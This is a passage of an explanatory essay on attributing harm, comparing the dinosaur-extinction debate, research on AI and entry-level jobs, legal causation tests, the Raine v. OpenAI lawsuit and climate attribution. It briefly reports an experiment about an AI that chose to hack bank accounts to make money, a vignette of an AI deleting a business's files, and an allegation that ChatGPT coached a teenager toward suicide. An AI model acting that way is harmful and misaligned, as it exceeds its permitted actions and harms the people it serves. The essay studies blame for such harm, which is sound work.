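Some claims on both sides conflict with later evidence. The review put the asteroid's sulphur at 100 to 500 billion tonnes or more and called this conservative, but a recent estimate from measured fallout is 67 billion. Keller wrote that the main phase of the Deccan eruptions ended at the extinction, but later dating by two rival laboratories shows that a large share of the lava erupted afterwards.

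Scientists who signed the review went on to test its claims. The review argued that the pattern of extinctions matched the expected effects of darkness and cold, but two years later its second author, Laia Alegret, published evidence that a collapse in the ocean's food supply had not caused the extinctions at sea. Keller hasn't changed sides either, and argues for volcanism again in *The Last Extinction* (2025).

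### Whether a computer can remove human bias

Cox and Keller used a computer to search for the history of volcanic gas, which seems to avoid these problems. According to the press release, *Study removes human bias from debate over dinosaurs' demise*, they "removed scientists from the debate and let the computers decide".

The search reduces one kind of bias. Someone who tries scenarios by hand may stop at the first one that suits them, which the computer doesn't do. But people chose the model, the data and the quantities that could vary. Cox says they gave the model only "the bare minimum of prior information", but they also had to decide what counted as the minimum.

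People also interpreted the model's output. A year earlier, Brenhin Keller had published a paper linking four of the five mass extinctions to volcanism. The press release then made a stronger claim about volcanic gas than the model could support. The result may still be right. A good check would be to let a supporter of the impact hypothesis choose the model, the data and the starting assumptions, and then run the same search.

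### Who studies AI and jobs

Several of the main studies of AI and jobs are connected to an organisation with a stake in the answer. One is *Looking for the Ladder*, in which Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that interest rates explain the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does.

| Study | Connection | Finding | Who might welcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Both work at Google, which sells AI | Interest rates are the likelier cause | Google, because it clears AI |
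| Raymond and Dillon | Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot | Copilot reduced hiring | Microsoft's critics, or its sales staff |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Stanford team that uses records from ADP and usage data from Anthropic | Beginners lost most where people use Claude to automate tasks | Anthropic's critics, or its sales staff |
| Ahn and Carollo | Both work at the Federal Reserve Board | AI has slightly raised unemployment | The Federal Reserve, because it shifts some blame from interest rates |

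As the last column shows, we can learn little from an affiliation alone. A finding that Copilot replaces junior programmers is bad publicity for Microsoft, but it also suggests to employers that the product saves money, so anyone determined to find a motive could find one for either result. The Federal Reserve is easy to overlook because it doesn't sell AI, but it set the interest rates that are the main alternative explanation.

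An author's affiliation is a reason to check a result, but it doesn't refute the result. The Google economists disclose theirs clearly. Their article gives both job titles and thanks the people who commented on it, including two senior Google executives, Ruth Porat and Kent Walker, and outside economists such as David Autor. Three of the article's main claims hold up to different degrees.

They say that job postings in exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022. The claim that the decline started early seems well supported, because Frank's team also found an early start in separate records.

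They also argue that a general hiring freeze would look as if it targeted young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires no one for a year, it will have no 22-year-olds, and its 22–25 group will have shrunk by 25% although nobody has lost a job. This arithmetic is correct regardless of who does it, but the payroll study suggests that effects like this can't explain the whole gap.

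The weakest claim is that exposed occupations are especially sensitive to interest rates. The Google economists note that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. These figures don't measure how much those industries cut jobs when rates rise. The payroll study's more direct, though imperfect, measure suggests the opposite of the economists' claim.

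The Stanford team's result on automation is harder to check because it depends on Anthropic's data and model. The best check would be to repeat the analysis with usage data from a rival AI company. If automation predicted the same losses in that data, errors in Anthropic's data would be unlikely to explain the result.

News reports can make a result sound firmer than the researchers do. In *‘It’s not going away’*, a Fortune article about Brynjolfsson, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the finding survived "every major counter-argument" and states as fact that AI is eliminating the first step of a career. Brynjolfsson, more cautious in the same article, calls the cause "whatever it is". The article also doesn't mention that controlling for education halves the gap.

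Reports that attribute less of the harm to AI have the same problem. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* tells readers that the economists work for Google, but its headline compares the sizes of the two effects, which the economists did not estimate.

### Forecasts from AI companies

AI companies helped make AI a suspect before there was much evidence. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Brynjolfsson's team published the first version of its payroll study three months later.

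Amodei knows more than most people about what AI will soon be able to do, but not necessarily about what employers will do with it. His forecast is also hard to test. The 11% fall in young workers in exposed occupations is far less than half, but the forecast runs to 2030 and he said only what "could" happen.

A forecast can't show what caused a decline that had already begun, but it can distort the evidence. If a chief executive predicts that AI will replace beginners, employers may repeat the prediction when they explain their layoffs, and graduates may repeat it in surveys. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite surveys in which graduates say that AI is reducing the number of entry-level jobs. Executives, employers and graduates then seem to agree, although all three views may come from one source. If employers act on the forecast, it may also help cause the job losses it predicted.

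### Blind tests

Geologists have tried to settle disputes with blind tests, in which specialists analyse samples without knowing which answer each sample should support. Ginsburg's *Results of Blind Tests to Resolve Controversies* describes two such tests that participants proposed at a 1988 conference in Snowbird, Utah.

The first was about where the iridium lay in the rocks near Gubbio. The organisers chose 16 samples, including decoys from other places, ground them to powder and sent portions to six analysts. Ginsburg reports that the results settled the controversy.

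The second test concerned the plankton at El Kef, which Keller thought had died out in stages and Smit thought had died out suddenly. *Blind Sample Test at el Kef* (Ginsburg, Smit and colleagues, 1997) explains that staff of Tunisia's geological survey dug the trenches and took 60 samples, so neither side collected them. The organisers sent six of the samples to specialists who did not know what order the samples came in.

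This test settled nothing. *Reproducibility of species recognition in modern planktonic foraminifera* (Al-Sabouni, Fenton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the four specialists found between 45 and 59 species in the Cretaceous samples, but only 16 species names appeared on all four lists. (Bosker's article gives the number of specialists as six.) Specialists can't agree on when species disappeared if they can't agree on which ones were present. The test's secrecy was also disputed, and Ginsburg defended it in *Not so blind El Kef test; reply* (1997).

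The iridium test probably worked better because each analyst measured one number in a well-mixed powder. At El Kef, each specialist prepared their own sediment and decided what counted as a species, so nobody could tell which step had caused the disagreement.

Al-Sabouni and colleagues avoided that problem by gluing 300 modern shells to each slide and asking 21 researchers, some working from photographs, to identify the same shells. On slides of the larger shells, they agreed with the most common answer 77% of the time on average, and people from the same school of training agreed more often. The disagreements hardly affected estimates of sea temperature but did affect counts of species, which are needed to settle the extinction debate.

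Economists could do something similar with payroll records. Someone outside the dispute could replace occupation names with codes and hide which occupations are exposed to AI. Rival teams would then choose their baselines and controls before seeing which choices make AI appear responsible for harm.

### Shared measures, joint work and public revisions

Opponents who disagree about the cause can still make progress by agreeing on the measurements. Smit and Keller did this in *The El Kef sections and sampling procedures* (1997), a short joint paper on how the samples were taken. Their teams still have different records of the site. In Smit's, the chalk content of the sediment recovers about one metre above the boundary, while in Keller's it is still low at two metres. But the two records match well if one is stretched to twice its length, which suggests that the teams disagree about the sediment's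 thickness as well as its chemistry.

In the jobs debate, Lambert and Schindler shared their measure of remote work with Brynjolfsson's team, so both teams can rule out that measure as the reason they disagree.

Shared standards, such as the Fish Canyon crystals in argon dating, do the same for laboratories. Economists have a rough equivalent in the AI exposure scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues released with their data and code. Iscenko and Curto Millet used these scores and believed that Brynjolfsson's team had too, so differences in how they ranked occupations are unlikely to explain their disagreement. But an error in a shared standard affects everyone who uses it, and some of the people who produced these scores worked at OpenAI.

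Published data also let rivals check results that suit their authors' sympathies. Michael Eddy, who helped produce the uranium–lead dates for the Deccan lavas, has collected rocks in India with Keller. Those dates put a large pulse of eruptions just before the extinction, as Keller would expect. Paul Renne, who worked on the argon dates, favoured the idea that the asteroid had sped up the eruptions. Because both sets of dates were public, Schoene's team could test them with the same statistical model.

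The same kind of check applies to experts who comment on other people's work. Thierry Adatte, who criticised the conclusions drawn from the New Mexico dinosaurs, has worked with Keller for years. Adatte's objection is still good, because it depends on the age of the rocks, which the dinosaur researchers measured themselves.

Researchers also help readers when they revise a headline figure openly and explain why. Brynjolfsson's team at Stanford did this when it changed its figure from 13% to 16% and then, using a simpler method, to 19%. The Google economists updated their article to give the 16% figure and kept a note of the original 13%. They also wrote that the Stanford team was revising its work partly in response to their comments.

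The Stanford team and ADP now publish regular updates on a free public dashboard, which covers 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. Outsiders can use it to see whether the gap is growing, but they would need the underlying payroll records to test a different explanation.

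## Deciding whether an attribution is strong enough to act on

A geologist who can't tell how much harm the Deccan eruptions did can wait for better dates, but a judge can't, because without a decision the injured person bears the loss. Governments have the same problem with AI's effect on entry-level jobs, since doing nothing while economists argue about it is also a policy choice.

Courts therefore accept weaker proof than scientists usually do. In English and American civil cases, claimants win if their account is more than 50% likely to be true. Many scientists want a result that is significant at the 95% level. That 95% isn't the probability that a claim is true, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the two standards can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. For example, the Copilot study's estimate of a 29% fall in technical hiring is compatible with no effect.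 A scientist may decline to draw a conclusion from it, while a court could reasonably find that Copilot probably reduced hiring.

In much of continental Europe, the judge must be personally convinced. This standard has no number attached, but *Constructing the causal chain* (Walker-Crawford, Petkov and colleagues, June 2026), a guide to climate lawsuits from the London School of Economics (LSE) and Imperial College London, places it clearly above 50%.

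### Four legal tests of causation

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which something counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. A hard frost and a strong weedkiller might each be enough to kill a plant alone. If both occur together, neither passes the test, and the attributable fraction for each is zero.

Many American courts ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. California's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause, so the frost and the weedkiller would both count. In ordinary cases, though, California judges can tell jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, which reintroduces the but-for test.

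When nobody can observe how an injury came about, a court may turn to statistics. The relative risk is the risk with an exposure divided by the risk without it. If the exposure never protects anyone, the chance that it made the difference to an exposed person's illness is:

chance = 1 − (1 ÷ relative risk)

A relative risk of 2 corresponds to a 50% probability that the exposure caused the harm, so some courts treat a relative risk above 2 as evidence that it probably did. Lord Phillips, then president of the UK Supreme Court, called a figure just over 2 "a tenuous basis" for that conclusion, partly because the underlying data may be unreliable.

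The most lenient test requires only that the defendant wrongfully and materially increased the risk. English judges applied it to mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that usually develops decades after someone inhales asbestos. A worker exposed by several employers could never show whose fibres caused the cancer, so every employer would have escaped liability under the but-for test.

The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) shows how much the choice of test matters. Enid Costello worked at a factory in Cheshire from 1966 to 1984 and died of mesothelioma in 2006. Her employer had wrongfully exposed her to a little asbestos, but everyone breathes in some from ordinary air. The trial judge found that the factory had raised her risk from 24 cases per million to 28.39, a relative risk of about 1.18. By the formula above, there was about a 15% chance that she would not have developed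 the disease without the factory's asbestos.

| Test | Did Mrs Costello's case pass? |
|---|---|
| But-for | No, because 15% is far below 50% |
| Substantial factor | Impossible to tell, because nobody knew which fibres had contributed to the cancer |
| Doubling of risk | No, because the risk rose by only 18% |
| Material increase in risk | Yes |

The trial judge applied the doubling test and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court agreed that a material increase in risk was enough. According to InsureReinsure, the Supreme Court also set a low threshold for what counts as material. The employer was liable for all the damage.

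The factory's full liability doesn't mean that it was solely responsible. In an earlier case, Britain's highest court ruled that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had added. Many victims would have received only part of their compensation, because former employers had often gone out of business. In 2006, Parliament passed a law making each liable employer responsible for the full amount. The law settled who should bear the cost of the uncertainty, but it didn't establish what had caused the disease.

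A rule like this is unlikely to help someone who blames AI for a lost job. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges who developed it, limited it to rival causes that do harm in the same way, so it would not cover a lung cancer that might have come from either asbestos or smoking. AI and high interest rates also reduce hiring in different ways.

### Why a fall in hiring doesn't show who lost a job

*Climate Causality* (2025), a chapter on climate lawsuits, distinguishes general causation, in which a factor changes how likely a kind of event is, from specific causation, in which it changes one particular event. The studies of entry-level jobs are about general causation, but a person who sues has to prove specific causation.

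Suppose 500 people apply to a firm that would have hired 100 of them without AI. If AI cuts its hiring by 29%, the firm hires 71 people and rejects 429. It would have rejected 400 anyway, so AI made the difference for only 29 of the 429, or about 7%. The relative risk of rejection is 429 ÷ 400, or 1.07, which is even lower than Mrs Costello's.

A larger effect wouldn't solve the problem. Even if AI led the firm to hire nobody, only 100 of the 500 rejected applicants, or 20%, would otherwise have been hired. An applicant would need evidence about her own case, such as an offer that the firm withdrew when it gave the work to a chatbot. Staff dismissed for that reason would be in a stronger position because they already had the jobs. They would still need to show that the employer broke a legal duty, and employers are generally free to cut staff or not to hire.

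### What the European Union's new liability law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. The old directive still governs earlier products.

The new directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data is used for work. It doesn't cover losing a job or never getting one. Lost wages count only if they result from a covered harm, such as an injury that stops someone from working.

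The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. This is hard when the company holds most of the evidence, so a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

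The court also presumes causation if the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A court relying on the presumption about typical damage could be misled when the same damage is common without the defect. If a faulty chatbot can cause anxiety, a user's anxiety is consistent with the defect, but many people who never used the chatbot are anxious too. Under the presumption, the company would have to show that something else probably caused the user's anxiety.

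Under the directive, the company owes the injured person the full amount even if another person's actions contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover some of it from others. A court can reduce the amount if the injured person was at fault.

### An American case in which other causes are in dispute

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT coached him to take his own life. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

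OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. ThePrint reports that, in its answer to the court, the company cited risk factors from several years before Adam used the chatbot, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the family's lawyer replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

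Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts show that he was already at risk, but not that he would have died without ChatGPT. Similarly, species weakened by warming from the Deccan eruptions might have survived if the asteroid had missed. The number of messages urging him to seek help is also incomplete evidence, because the effect of the conversations depends on everything else the chatbot wrote. The chat history records both sides of those conversations, which is far better evidence than geologists usually have, but it can't show what he would have done without them.

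The court has not ruled on causation in this case. An order from the Superior Court of California (2026) lists it among similar suits that came before a judge on 30 January 2026 for possible coordination. The Tech Justice Law Project reports that another family's case joined the coordinated proceeding, number 5431, on 3 February. The latest reported hearing was in July. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the judge was still planning how to handle about two dozen suits, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

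### How jurors move blame from an AI system to a victim

If a case like this reaches a jury, the jurors may want to blame the AI, which American law doesn't allow. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested where that blame goes (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*). They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two short fictional cases each, such as one where an AI deleted a business's files. The participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

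The table shows one participant's answers and two ways of redistributing the AI's share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. That is a problem only if the company should take the whole share. A less demanding standard lets each party's share grow in proportion, and the victim or the user received more than that in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

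The share of fault assigned to a victim affects how much money they receive. In a state that deducts that share, a person with a $100,000 loss would receive $90,000 if they were 10% at fault but $75,000 if they were 25% at fault. In a few states, a victim who is even partly at fault receives nothing.

Real juries may behave differently, because they hear evidence and discuss it, whereas these participants worked alone from short written accounts. But other experiments also suggest that judgments about one suspect depend on who else is in the story. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people read about an AI system that was told to make money and chose to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. When the user ordered the hacking instead, the ratings were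 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the user's rating but not the AI's. Anyone who divides blame should therefore list all possible causes before assigning a share to any of them.

### What climate science can prove in court

Climate scientists have spent two decades connecting a global cause to particular events. They use a climate model to estimate how likely an event is in today's climate and how likely it would have been without human-caused warming. The fraction of the risk attributable to warming is:

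fraction = 1 − P₀ ÷ P₁

The fraction of attributable risk is 1 − P₀/P₁, where P₀ is the event's probability without warming and P₁ is its probability with it. An early study found that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a European summer as hot as that of 2003. Suppose the chance rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 (the starting figure is invented). The fraction is then 1 − 0.001/0.002, or 50%. Over many such summers, half would not have happened without warming, but this doesn't mean that warming supplied half of the heat.

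This is an attributable fraction, calculated the same way as the 15% for Mrs Costello. It works for human emissions as a whole but is much less useful against a single company. One company's emissions may be well under 1% of the total, and the chance of a heatwave would hardly change without them.

Courts have been more receptive to the legal argument than to individual claims. Walker-Crawford and colleagues count more than 80 lawsuits since 2015 that seek to make large emitters pay for climate harm. None had succeeded on both the facts and the law by June 2026. Walker-Crawford has advised organisations involved in climate litigation.

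The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, in the Peruvian farmer Luciano Lliuya's case against the German energy company RWE. Lliuya feared that a glacial lake would flood his home. The court in Hamm accepted that a company could in principle be liable for its part in such a risk, even if it had produced only 0.38% of global industrial carbon dioxide emissions. But it dismissed the claim because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching his property within 30 years at about 1%, so it never had to judge the evidence linking RWE's emissions to the melting glacier.

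In December 2025 a Swiss court also allowed four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari to proceed against the cement company Holcim. In March 2026 a Belgian court agreed to hear a farmer's case against TotalEnergies, but paused it to await a related case in Paris. Walker-Crawford and colleagues say that methods for estimating damage still work best at the scale of a region or country. This makes one person's loss harder to estimate, an obstacle that a rejected job applicant also faces.

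Lloyd and Shepherd (2021), in *Climate change attribution and legal contexts*, are more optimistic about arguing from general findings to one person's harm. They discuss *Juliana v. United States*, in which a climate scientist used evidence about warming in Alaska to explain thawing ground and wildfires near one young man's home. The government's expert called this an unsupported leap because it left out other influences, such as forest management. Lloyd and Shepherd reply that the inference is ordinary deduction, like knowing that an apple is red because it came from a basket of red apples. The court dismissed the case on other grounds, so it didn't settle the point.

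The argument is sound when the general finding applies to all or nearly all cases in the group. It fails for the rejected applicants because the finding applies to only about 7 in every 100 of them.

Climate scientists have a great advantage over geologists who study extinctions because heatwaves recur, while there was only one Chicxulub impact. Scientists can compare the number of heatwaves in a model with the number in weather records and correct the model if the match is poor. The method is less reliable for droughts, which depend on rainfall and land use as well as heat, and for countries with few weather records. Economists can observe many firms, but AI changes so quickly that evidence from one year may not apply to the next.

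### How much evidence each decision needs

The evidence that a decision requires depends on the cost of being wrong. If an action helps only when AI is the cause, it is worthwhile when:

probability that AI is the cause × harm the action would prevent > cost of the action

Suppose a scheme costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of harm if AI is the cause, but do nothing otherwise. It is worth trying if the probability that AI is the cause is above 20%. If the scheme costs $40 million, that probability has to be above 80%.

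| Decision | What the evidence should show | The evidence on entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | AI is a plausible cause of a serious harm | Strong enough |
| Aid to those harmed | The harm is real and the aid would reduce it | Good for white-collar industries, weaker for the whole country |
| Regulation of AI | AI causes some of the harm and the rule would prevent it | Moderate for junior coding jobs at large firms, weak for most others |
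| Liability | A defendant broke a legal duty and so caused one person's loss | Too weak unless there is evidence about that person |

Aid often requires less certainty about the cause, because an unemployed graduate needs an income whether AI or interest rates are to blame. The cause still affects which aid will work, since better remote training would not bring back tasks that AI now does.

These decisions don't always need evidence in this order. A cheap rule that a government can easily reverse, such as a duty to report when AI replaces a job, may need less evidence than an expensive aid programme.

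### Records to keep now

Researchers will be able to attribute harm to AI much more reliably if firms start keeping the right records now. The most basic record is the date each team began using AI. A firm should record this separately from the date it decided to buy the software and the date it bought it, because managers may stop hiring in anticipation of AI.

Firms should also record which tasks people give to AI, and whether it completes them or only helps. These records are most useful alongside a list of vacancies that includes those the firm planned and then cancelled, since jobs that were never advertised may not be recorded anywhere else. The firm should write down the reason for each cancellation at the time.

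A firm that introduces AI in stages can run its own experiment, one that leaves fewer doubts than the Copilot study's contract reviews. If it has 40 similar offices, it can draw lots to choose 20 that get the software in March, and give it to the rest in September. Until September, a clear difference in hiring between the two groups would probably be due to the software. The firm should record when it told the second group about the plan, since those offices might cut hiring before the software arrives.

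When an AI system causes an accident, investigators need a log they can trust. Du and Chen (2026) explain in *Audita* that developers usually design logs for fixing bugs, so people in a legal dispute can question who wrote an entry, where it belongs in the sequence and whether someone deleted others. Their proposed system makes each AI agent sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it acted on, then seals them in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also reruns events with one command removed to test whether the harm would still have happened. An exact rerun requires the same version of the model, so firms would need to preserve that too. The system can't detect instructions given outside the recorded channel.

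The EU's new disclosure rule covers only evidence that a company has at its disposal, so it can't help a court if the company never kept logs. Lawmakers also need to require companies to keep logs before an accident happens, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.
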